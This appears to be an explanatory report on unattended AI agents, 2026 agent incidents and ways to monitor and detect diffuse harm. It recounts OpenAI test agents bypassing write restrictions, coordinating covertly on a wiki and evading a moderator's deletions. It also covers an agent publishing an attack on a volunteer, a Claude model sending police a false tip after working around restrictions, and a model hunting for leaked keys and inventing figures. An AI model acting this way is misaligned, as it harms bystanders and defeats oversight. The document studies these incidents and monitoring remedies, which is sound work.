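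The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, conducted a more detailed online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff had not known about. 65% reported a security incident involving an agent. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, according to the news site The Paypers. The Alliance uses the term "retirement debt" for agents that stay in place after their work is over and keep their permissions and credentials.

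Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey and could benefit from alarming results. That interest could have influenced the questions and the choice of which results to emphasise. If the 418 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 65% would be about five percentage points. That margin does not account for differences between people who chose to take part and those who did not, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them.

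The wording is also ambiguous, since "agent or workflow" could include a simple script that forwards invoices. Security staff who discovered an unknown agent may have had poor oversight before, or unusually good tools for finding one. In the survey, 68% claimed high visibility and 82% had found unknown agents. These answers are compatible, because a company that searches thoroughly will find more, though the Cloud Security Alliance regards the combination as a sign of misplaced confidence.

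The survey's figure on retirement is the closest of these to a measure of orphaned agents. It supports the conclusion that many organisations lack a routine that would catch such agents, but the figure does not measure how many there are or how old they are. A small company with no formal process may still delete an agent when the project ends, and even an excellent process at a large company may miss every agent that staff never registered.

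The survey is an even poorer guide to harm that falls on outsiders. Among organisations that had incidents, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disruption and 35% financial losses. All of them reported some effect on the business, perhaps because respondents counted only incidents that had one. A company whose agent slightly overcharged thousands of customers might have profited from it and would have had no incident to report.

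### Why incident databases miss gradual harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor groups news articles about an event and uses AI to write a summary and decide whether the event counts as an incident. This can be unreliable, as its entries on DseWiki show. DseWiki is a German programming wiki that agents linked to OpenAI used as a message board in 2026.

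The monitor has two entries for the episode, which happened in 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* has it starting in May 2023. Someone counting incidents would count it twice, in the wrong year both times. The wrong dates would be a bigger problem for someone studying detection lag, the time between the start of a harm and its discovery by someone able to act, because the episode would seem to have gone unnoticed for two or three years.

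Two bad entries do not show how common such errors are across the monitor, and better checking could fix them. The test for what counts as an incident is a more serious problem for studying slow harm. Both entries qualified because the use of an AI system had already led directly to harm. The insurance agent that costs each household £4 a month might satisfy that test in principle, but no journalist is likely to write about one household's bill. If a newspaper eventually covered a study of a million such bills, the monitor could record the whole loss as one entry, with the same weight as one vandalised website.

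A rising number of entries is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean more harm, more agents, or more journalists writing about agents.

### The number most worth measuring

The most useful missing number on persistence is how long agents keep running after people stop paying attention to them. A simple count would be less informative, because agents with very different lifetimes can produce the same total. The earlier example reached 20,000 orphaned agents with 1,000 abandoned each month, but so would 10,000 abandoned each month if each lasted only two months. A three-month expiry date would remove most of the agents in the first case but far fewer in the second.

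Model developers and cloud companies could estimate these lifetimes without reconstructing anyone's sessions. They could identify accounts that still send automated requests although no person has logged in for 90 days, then check each month how many remain active. These counts would show how quickly unattended agents stop and whether a minority keep running for two or three years.

Many unattended agents are doing what their owners want, so the companies would also have to ask a random sample of owners whether they had forgotten about their agents. If 5% of 500 owners had, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The survey would probably underestimate the problem, because owners who never replied are the most likely to have abandoned an agent. One account may also run many agents, and the count would miss open-weight models on private computers.

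## Reported incidents that went unnoticed or unstopped

Unlike most of the experiments, three incidents from 2026 affected people who had not agreed to take part. Test agents filled an old wiki with messages, an agent with an unknown operator publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, and Anthropic's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Enough is known about each incident to estimate how long it took someone to notice and who could have stopped it.

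### DseWiki

DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began posting there on 24 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Cornelißen points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026) that the wiki runs from Graz in Austria, although most reports called it a German website.

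These agents were under test at OpenAI and were not available to the public. They were supposed to look up information on the web within a time limit, reading websites without writing to them. But they left answers and links for one another on the wiki. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions and set up pages that helped them work out when their sessions were about to end.

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported the incident in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and counted about 18,000 posts by agents using more than 3,700 names. About 17,000 were on DseWiki and the rest on other sites.

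A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began to remove them. According to Willison's (2026) summary, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, or more than one a minute. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

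Most of the known burden fell on the moderator. According to a second-hand account published by eChai, a network for start-up founders, the agents created about 400 pages a day for five days while the moderator deleted about 100 a day, which would leave a backlog of some 1,500 pages. The moderator then reportedly spent every evening for five weeks clearing up. If each session took an hour, that would be 35 hours of unpaid work.

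The moderator noticed the posts after nine days but could only delete them. OpenAI could stop the agents, but it seems to have taken about four weeks to find out what they were doing. Visitors from its San Francisco network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and the edits stopped the next day. Von Arx and colleagues infer that staff discovered the activity and shut it down, which the timing makes likely but doesn't prove. *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* (Chris, 2026) reports that somebody restricted write access after the posts. If that was the wiki's host, the agents may have been locked out instead. The activity also didn't end completely, because there was another burst of edits, on a different topic, on 1 and 2 July.

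The public found out 103 days after the first post, and only because outsiders were searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Von Arx and colleagues began that search after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and they found the wiki in late August. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters report that broke the story, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

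OpenAI at first replied that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. A day later it acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident", but did not explain what it had known or why it had waited (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’ and need for more transparency*). Its statement said it had classified the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, which it had historically treated as a research question to be covered in technical publications. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and, by its own account, made it public the next day.

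This difference matters for slow harm because thousands of unwanted wiki posts may not set off the established procedure that a break-in does. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) offers a harsher explanation, that OpenAI covered up the incident. As evidence, Mowshowitz cites a 31 August letter in which the company answered questions from members of Congress without mentioning the wiki. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) later wrote to ask how OpenAI had failed to notice so many posts and when it learned that its agents were using other sites.

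Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts. Nobody can test this, and OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated. But the breach began on 9 July, 17 days after the main activity on the wiki ended, which left some time for a warning to have an effect.

### The other websites

DseWiki was unusual mainly for the number of posts. Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, used an agent to search other sites for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Volunteers soon listed at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most had only a handful of posts, much of the activity had not been independently confirmed, and nobody had traced most of the sites to a particular company. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, put the number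 at more than 20 and explained that the totals differed because people counted differently and were still searching.

These smaller cases look more like diffuse harm than the wiki does. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. A teacher who found 30 strange links would probably assume they were spam and delete them. Their significance becomes clear only when someone finds the same phrases on a dozen unrelated sites.

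Agents requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university's public traffic log recorded their queries, including one person's access key for a crime-statistics service. Anyone who found the key could misuse it until its owner cancelled it, even long after the agents had gone.

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the disclosures on 17 September under a new reporting framework. Outsiders kept finding other incidents. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent the foundation's servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) emphasises that no hack succeeded and that Wikimedia had to discover the activity itself.

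Willison asks how so many separate agents found the same obscure wiki, and suggests that the model may have learned where to look during training. If so, new agents built on that model might return to the wiki even after every page was deleted. This is a guess, but OpenAI could confirm it or rule it out from its training records.

### MJ Rathbun

The people who dealt with an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun" knew almost at once that something was wrong, but they could not tell who was responsible. In February 2026 the agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands each contribution and had reserved this easy task for newcomers to learn on.

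The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. It had searched his past work for evidence of hypocrisy and attributed the rejection to prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if necessary. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which anyone can install without proving who they are. GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the agent's account and blog, could have suspended both. That would have stopped the agent from posting there, but only the operator could shut it down.

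About a week after the attack, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

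Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted on its own. His conclusion rests partly on the word of its anonymous operator, who had a reason to avoid blame. However, the instructions the operator released make the behaviour easier to understand, since they included having strong opinions and pushing back when the agent thought it was right.

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Somebody still controlled the agent during that time, so it was not strictly orphaned. This made little practical difference to Shambaugh, because an operator who stays hidden is as hard to reach as one who has forgotten the agent. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on its GitHub account stopped.

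The harm fell mainly on one person, so it was not diffuse, but some of it could be delayed. Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and treat its accusations as true. The news site Ars Technica had already added another error to the public record by publishing an article about the incident with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article because of the invented quotations.

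As a programmer who understands agents and has a widely read blog, Shambaugh was also well placed to explain what happened and draw a reply from the operator. Someone without those advantages might find a similar attack months later while searching for their own name, and never learn that an agent wrote it.

### Claude and the Philadelphia tip

In the MJ Rathbun case, the victim knew about the harm but not who was behind it. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, the company had run the agents itself and still took months to find at least one of their actions. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes what Claude models did on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Usually, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

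In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently misled nobody. Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, which seems fair given the known facts. But the outcome depended on how the police site handled the tip. A more convincing tip could have taken up detectives' time, cast suspicion on an innocent person or given a victim's family false hope.

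Marking a message as spam also removes a reason to investigate it. The police had no need to find out who had sent the tip, and if they had tried, they might have looked for a human prankster. Anthropic was much better placed to connect the tip to the agent because it had developed the agent and was also operating it. Neither a hidden operator nor a lack of access to the agent therefore explains its delay.

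By the time anyone understood what had happened, the model had finished its work and sent the tip. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which could prevent similar actions during tests but could not withdraw the tip.

### How the cases compare

| | DseWiki | MJ Rathbun | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | Test agents left about 17,000 posts on a little-used wiki | An agent published an attack on a volunteer | A model sent police a false murder tip |
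| **Who bore the cost** | The moderator | Scott Shambaugh | The police, though the tip was marked as spam |
| **Detection lag** | Nine days for the moderator, about four weeks for OpenAI | Very short for Shambaugh | About two months, including reporting |
| **Who could stop it** | OpenAI, and in part the wiki's host | The operator, and in part GitHub | Anthropic, while the model was running |
| **What remained** | Weeks of clean-up, and the edit history | The accusations, and copies of them | A false entry in a police system |

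Detection lag includes the time it takes to notice an effect, connect it to an agent, and reach someone who can stop that agent. Shambaugh noticed quickly but could not reach the operator. The DseWiki moderator had a clue to the source, because about half the names suggested a link with OpenAI, but anyone could have entered those names. At Anthropic, people who could stop the model were close at hand, but noticing the effect took longer.

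The three incidents therefore need different remedies. Better logs might have helped Anthropic find the false tip sooner, but Shambaugh still would not have known whom to contact. A reliable agent identifier could have helped Shambaugh and the moderator, but it would have helped Anthropic little because the company already had access to its own agents.

None of the three incidents closely resembles an agent that overcharges a million households by £4 a month. Each left something that a person could read and recognise as strange, such as a page of coded messages or an insulting blog post. A typical diffuse harm would therefore probably take longer to find than these incidents did.

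### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Journalists and politicians regularly call such agents "rogue". The word implies that the agent broke away from the people in charge of it, and arguably misdescribes ordinary failures of configuration and responsibility.

In each case, people had made choices that allowed the harm. OpenAI connected its agents to the web and relied on a restriction that Willison considers naive. MJ Rathbun's operator told an agent to push back, gave it a blog and did not read what it published. Anthropic gave models under evaluation access to live websites. If a company's badly configured mailing software sent 17,000 unwanted messages, people would ask who had set it up and why nobody was checking, and few would say that the software had gone rogue. Cornelißen reports that Reuters called the behaviour on the further websites in some ways "closer to spam" than to hacking.

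The DseWiki agents were still pursuing their assigned goal, but they pursued it too hard by sharing answers that would help them do well on a timed task. Calling such agents "rogue" can easily shift responsibility away from humans, although Chan and colleagues stressed in 2023 that calling a system agentic does not.

A faulty restriction explains how the agents could write to the wiki, but not why they made backup copies when somebody deleted their pages. Larsen told Axios that the behaviour was "very obviously against lab intentions". Mowshowitz adds that the agents had an ordinary search task, so a test that asked them to hack cannot explain their conduct. Januschewsky defines a rogue agent as one that acts outside its intended limits, for instance by getting round restrictions. The wiki agents and most of Claude's actions fit that definition, which does not imply any desire to escape.

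The choice of model also seems to matter. The models in Vaid's cheating experiments behaved differently from one another, which they should not have done if the only cause were how people had set up the task.

In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gives a more worrying interpretation, that agents will increasingly invent their own ways to communicate and that this could help them develop goals their developers never intended. The published messages do not show agents developing such goals. Seetharaman and Satter quote an academic who compared the messages to an underground network "hell-bent on achieving a task or mission", but the task was still the one OpenAI had set. The evidence is also incomplete, since Von Arx and colleagues could read the agents' posts but were uncertain exactly what the agents had done (TagTeam, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox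 on public wiki*).

In discussions of slow harm, the greatest drawback of the term "rogue" may be that it leads people to overlook agents that cause harm without breaking any rules. A hiring agent that undervalues one group of applicants and an agent that buys insurance and always accepts the first quote both stay within their permissions and do what their operators asked. A company that watches only for agents that break the rules would find nothing wrong with either.

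### What the cases leave out

These cases show that AI companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Estimating how often this happens would require knowing the total number of runs. A single false tip could come from a model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs or once in ten million. The incidents are also not evidence that either OpenAI or Anthropic is safer than the other, because a company that searches its own records carefully will have more to disclose.

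The way people look for cases also skews which ones they find. Volunteers found the other websites by searching for names and phrases that the DseWiki agents had used. This works well for agents that leave signed messages in public, but it would miss any that wrote in private documents, used different words or left no text.

Incident databases do not solve the problem, because the same events can count as one incident or three depending on the database. The OECD monitor has two misdated entries for DseWiki and another, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), that combines the wiki posts with the Hugging Face breach. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists a single incident, correctly dated 24 May 2026.

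The total harm is just as uncertain. Nobody has published a full estimate for even one of these cases, and an estimate for the wiki would depend mostly on how one values a volunteer's time. Small harms elsewhere could easily add up to more. If 10,000 public bodies each spent ten minutes a month on one false message from an agent, they would lose nearly 1,700 hours a month, about the work of ten full-time staff. Each body would see only one odd message a month and have no reason to report it.

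Researchers could at least estimate how many websites the searchers have missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. If two teams search independently, the overlap between their lists indicates how much of the total each has found. With *A* sites on one list, *B* on the other and *M* on both, the estimated total is

*N* = (*A* × *B*) / *M*

If one team found 12 sites and another found 14, with eight in common, they would have found 18 sites between them, and the estimated total would be 21. The method assumes that being on one list makes a site no more likely to be on the other. The volunteers broke that assumption by working from the same published data, so they would tend to find and miss the same sites. Their lists would overlap too much, and the estimate would be too low. A useful second team would start from a different source, such as the server records of a random sample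 of small websites.

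## Monitoring agents and detecting harm in the aggregate

The volunteers who investigated the DseWiki agents had to work out from deleted pages what the agents had done. Reliable markers on the posts, or a log held outside OpenAI, would have shortened the investigation. Chan and colleagues (2024) examine three ways to learn who uses agents, and where, why and how: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Most of these measures deal with one agent at a time. Finding a diffuse harm would also require combining records from many agents.

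### Who holds which record

An agent identifier shows other people or systems that they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which agent it is or whose it is. It could be a watermark in a picture or an extra line in a request to a website. An "agent card" could add details such as the agent's goals, tools and any previous incidents. If a regulator received complaints about a scam, it could use the identifier to find the card and then ask the company running the agent to investigate.

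In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens. The deployer usually does this. It is the company that runs the agent, or the model inside it, as a service, and is often also the developer. Monitoring need not involve storing anything, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation. Because the checks must be immediate, they work best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on a particular tool. The software could also compare activity across agents, for example by raising an alert when prices set by many of them start to move together.

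Activity logs are stored records of what an agent received and did. A deployer can log all of an agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a shop or bank sees only its own dealings with the agent. Logs are useful for investigating delayed harm if they are kept after the agent stops running, which may happen long before anyone notices the damage. If the operator has replaced the agent with a new one that has the same instructions and memory, investigators would need to join the two agents' logs. Many business customers, however, don't want logs kept for long. In 2024, Google offered a "no-logging" service that kept logs for only 72 hours.

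| Measure | Who holds the record | What it reveals | What happens on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifier** | The website, bank or person dealing with the agent | That an agent is involved, and perhaps which one | The owner can leave it off |
| **Real-time monitoring** | The deployer or a service provider, if either keeps a record | Clear breaches of rules, as they happen | No deployer is watching |
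| **Activity log** | The deployer, with partial records at each service | What the agent did, for later investigation | Only the services' partial records may exist |

Private machines are a serious gap in monitoring because anyone can run an open-weight model at home. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask customers who rent large amounts of computing power to prove that they have safeguards. This check would miss an orphaned agent on one cheap server. Banks and websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent might get round this by using the website as a person would.

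*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, adds another source of information about private agents: reports from the people and other agents that deal with them. The public learned about the agent MJ Rathbun in much this way, when Scott Shambaugh wrote about its attack.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an agent renews a household's insurance on an insurer's website. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way for the insurer to check which service the agent comes from. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it would work. Applied to this purchase, the steps are:

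1. The company that provides the agent creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The householder asks the agent to renew the policy.
3. The agent prepares a request to the insurer's website, signs it with the private key and includes the address of the public key.
4. The insurer's server fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature. Until then the address is only a claim, because anyone can write any address in a request.
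5. If the signature matches, the insurer knows that the signer holds a key belonging to that address. It can record the address and decide whether to allow, limit or block the agent.
6. The insurer checks by other means that the agent may spend the householder's money, then takes payment and issues the policy.

A valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether its intentions are good or whether anyone authorised the purchase. Anyone who copies a signed request may be able to send it again until the signature expires. An agent with a bad reputation can also move to a new address. Meunier and Major accept these limits, since they designed the system for honest agents whose operators want websites to recognise them.

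The signature identifies a service, so a million households using the same agent could all appear under one address. This could help somebody find a diffuse harm, although it would not help the insurer trace a particular customer. If insurers recorded the address with each sale, a researcher could check whether that service's customers pay £4 a month more than similar households.

Tracing one purchase takes more information. Chan and colleagues (2025) propose that each running copy of an agent could have its own ID, which could also cover any further agents it creates. What they call identity binding would link the agent to a verified person or company. A trusted intermediary could hold the householder's name and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action, so the insurer need not see it.

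Other drafts would cover more of the transaction. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a standard card giving an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. For step 6, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give one service limited access to their account at another. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes audit records that connect what a user wanted with what agents then did, even when several organisations were involved.

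The insurer might also want a certificate confirming, for instance, that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. The reliability of such certificates depends on the organisations that issue them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites TRUSTe had certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

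### Signatures in use and schemes on paper

Signed requests are the furthest along in adoption. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported in January that OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard were already using them for agent traffic. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, so the method also has support from companies that handle a large share of web traffic.

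It is not yet a finished standard. An IETF working group has adopted the September draft, meaning it has agreed to develop it. A working group has also adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page. Other schemes have less backing. *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious system, in which each agent carries a signed contract listing its permitted tools and spending limits. No working group had adopted it when Larsson published it in April. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless updated.

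Developers also have a reason to keep their agents anonymous, since websites may block agents that identify themselves. Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity, and according to Srinivasan, Amazon's main complaint is that Perplexity's Comet browser presents itself as ordinary Chrome. For most products in the AI Agent Index, developers published no stable details that a website could use to recognise the agent.

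Chan and colleagues suggest rewarding openness with a separate "agent channel" that is faster and has fewer limits than the website people use. They warn that there may be little time to set up such channels, because agents will need them less as they get better at using ordinary websites.

Wide adoption would show that signatures are practical, but not that they reduce harm. A better test would compare complaints about agents with and without identifiers and measure how often and how quickly investigators found the operator.

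### Why watching single agents misses diffuse harm

Suppose an agent sends bills for thousands of businesses, and 1.0% of the bills are wrong. The developer updates the model, and the error rate rises to 1.1%. A company that sends 2,400 bills a year would expect 24 wrong bills before the update and about 26 after it, a difference no manager would notice. If the agent sends 100 million bills a year across all its customers, the update causes 100,000 extra errors a year.

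To detect the change, somebody has to compare enough bills from before and after the update. For two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rate has not changed in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.010 and 0.011,

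*n* ≈ 7.85 × 0.020779 / 0.000001 ≈ 163,000

The company with 2,400 bills a year would need 68 years of bills from before the update and another 68 years of bills from after it. Together, a hundred such companies could collect enough in about eight months before the update and eight months after it, and 10,000 companies could do so in less than three days before and three days after.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small change takes far more data than detecting a large one. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 bills in each group, while a rise from 1.0% to 1.05% would take about 637,000.

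Someone also has to identify which bills are wrong. If customers report only one error in ten, the recorded rates are 0.10% and 0.11%, and the number of bills needed to tell them apart rises to more than 1.6 million. Checking a random sample of bills by hand could therefore be more useful than collecting a much larger number of complaints. Some errors, such as rejecting a good job applicant, may not be recognisable from the log.

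Monitoring for changes in a single agent would miss many of these harms. Larsson would require systems to suspend an agent if its behaviour drifted beyond its contract, for instance by using more and more data. This rule would miss an agent that had overpaid for insurance by £4 a month since its first day while staying within its budget, because its behaviour would not have drifted.

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. Comparing outcomes is therefore more valuable, because researchers can count wrong bills without understanding the model's reasoning or observing its misconduct as it happens.

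### Who could pool the data

Deployers have the most data on what agents do, and they know exactly when a model changes. But they often cannot see what happens after an agent acts, and they may have promised business customers not to keep logs. They also have a conflict of interest. Chan and colleagues note that agents could subtly favour their developers, much as large online platforms favour their own products, and a deployer that benefited would have little reason to look for such favouritism.

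Banks, insurers and job sites see agents' transactions from the other side. If a payment company could tell agents apart, it could compare refunds on purchases by different agents, including those from rival developers, but only for its own customers.

A regulator could require several companies to supply records and then combine them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, similarly collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

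The German petrol study is good evidence that pooling data can reveal a diffuse harm, because the economists relied on a compulsory national record of prices. Pricing software also used that record, so a database of agents' transactions might be safer if only regulators and approved researchers could use it.

If errors rise after an update, the cause might be the update, a new tax rule or a busy season, and more data alone will not show which. A developer could test this by first giving the update to a randomly chosen half of its business customers. Both halves would face the same tax rule and season, so a lasting difference between them would probably come from the update.

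Such a comparison needs many companies as well as many bills, because some companies keep better records than others. If companies' error rates varied with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, detecting the same rise would take about 460 companies in each group for a year, compared with 68 if companies did not differ. Also measuring each company's error rate before the update would remove much of that variation.

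### Following a whole history of use

Some harms depend on the order of events, so even a large collection of separate actions might not reveal them. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, but together the conversations make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. They use "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to overlook such harms by focusing on catastrophes, identifiable incidents and single replies.

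They recommend testing a system over a series of sessions and changing one thing at a time, such as the order in which a user reveals information, the gaps between sessions, or whether the system has a memory. Testers would then check whether the system corrects an early mistake or keeps building on it. Simulated users can help find such behaviour, but only studies of real people can show that it affects them.

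Some studies of this kind exist. Li and colleagues cite one in which three weeks of repeated use of a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. Researchers could study a purchasing agent in the same way, following a year of purchases to check whether the agent considered fewer and fewer sellers.

OpenAI already uses a related method on ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. AI "judges" look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have caused this, and group the cases by common themes. This can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single conversation. But because the method starts from the user's displeasure, it would probably miss a householder who is satisfied but overpaying for insurance, or a person harmed by someone else's agent.

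Long studies are expensive and might delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the amount of evidence should depend on the product. A tool for one isolated task needs less study than an adviser that people consult every day for years. Developers could also try reversible safeguards while they wait for the results.

### Incident reports and OpenAI's disclosure framework

Deployers can miss harm that happens beyond their own systems. For example, if one agent passes a malicious instruction to another company's agent, the first agent's deployer may never learn what the second one did. Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore want people and agents to be able to report what they encounter. A working system would need to filter out false reports, which agents could produce in large numbers, and somebody would have to act on the genuine ones. Existing public databases record some events wrongly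 and cannot require a government or company to respond.

People report only what they notice, so reporting systems are limited as a way to find diffuse harm. Reports would be more useful if they included the agent's identifier, which could show that ten minor complaints from ten cities concern the same agent. Reporting forms should also let people describe a pattern over several months, as Li and colleagues recommend, without having to point to one bad message.

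Companies can also report on themselves. OpenAI promised to publish rules for doing so after outsiders revealed the DseWiki posts, 103 days after the first one. It had signed a European Union code of practice that sets reporting deadlines, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that these did not cover this kind of event.

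The company kept its promise on 16 September with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published alongside six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how the framework works. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure**: OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
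- **Minor investigation**: it publishes within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation**: the process takes longer, and this track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties.

Under the voluntary framework, OpenAI may publish an early notice while it investigates, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

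The six reports are detailed. In one case, a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for access keys that other people had accidentally exposed, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In another, models in training used an internal software store as a message board, much as other agents had used DseWiki.

Some of the disclosures came late. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened in October 2025, and OpenAI says it observed all six incidents in the previous six months. If both statements are exact, the company took more than four months to notice the October incident and up to six more to disclose it.

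The framework is weakest where outsiders most need it. A case like DseWiki affects a third party, so it would probably go on the slowest track. The rules also concern misalignment, so an agent that follows its instructions but costs many strangers a little money might not qualify. Outside searches are still necessary. Less than three weeks after OpenAI published the framework, the Wikimedia Foundation reported activity that it had discovered itself and attributed to OpenAI's agents.

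### Privacy and the power of gatekeepers

If an agent books someone's medical appointments, answers their email and pays their bills, its log records much of that person's daily life. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of their activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or companies could abuse this access. A few firms also dominate cloud computing, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

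Linking agents to named people could also discourage whistleblowers, and criminals could use a leaked list of IDs to find the agents that handle valuable accounts.

The usual response to privacy concerns is to collect less data and restrict access to it. Chan and colleagues propose matching the amount of data collected to the risk of the activity and giving each organisation only the data it needs. A regulator might normally see only totals, and have to convince an independent adjudicator before seeing a named person's records. Users could also let a trust that represents them make decisions about their data.

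This reply is strong for diffuse harm, because investigators can often find it using only totals. In the billing example, an investigator would compare about 1,630 errors with 1,793. Differential privacy adds a small random amount to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is included. Changing these totals by one or two would barely affect the comparison.

Detecting delayed harm is harder to reconcile with privacy. To connect a decision with its effects three years later, investigators may need detailed records that have been kept for those three years and can still be linked to a person. Deleting logs after 72 hours protects customers from leaks and surveillance, but also destroys evidence they might later need.

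The other main objection is that identifiers could give too much power to whoever issues them. Srinivasan supports verified identity but warns that a new cartel could form if only agents approved by a handful of providers can use the web. An approved agent may also serve some people badly, for example because it doesn't work well in their language.

Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates and has helped make encrypted connections common. A similar body could issue agent identifiers to hobbyists and small companies. That would keep access open, but a free, automatically issued identifier would reveal little about whether its owner was trustworthy.

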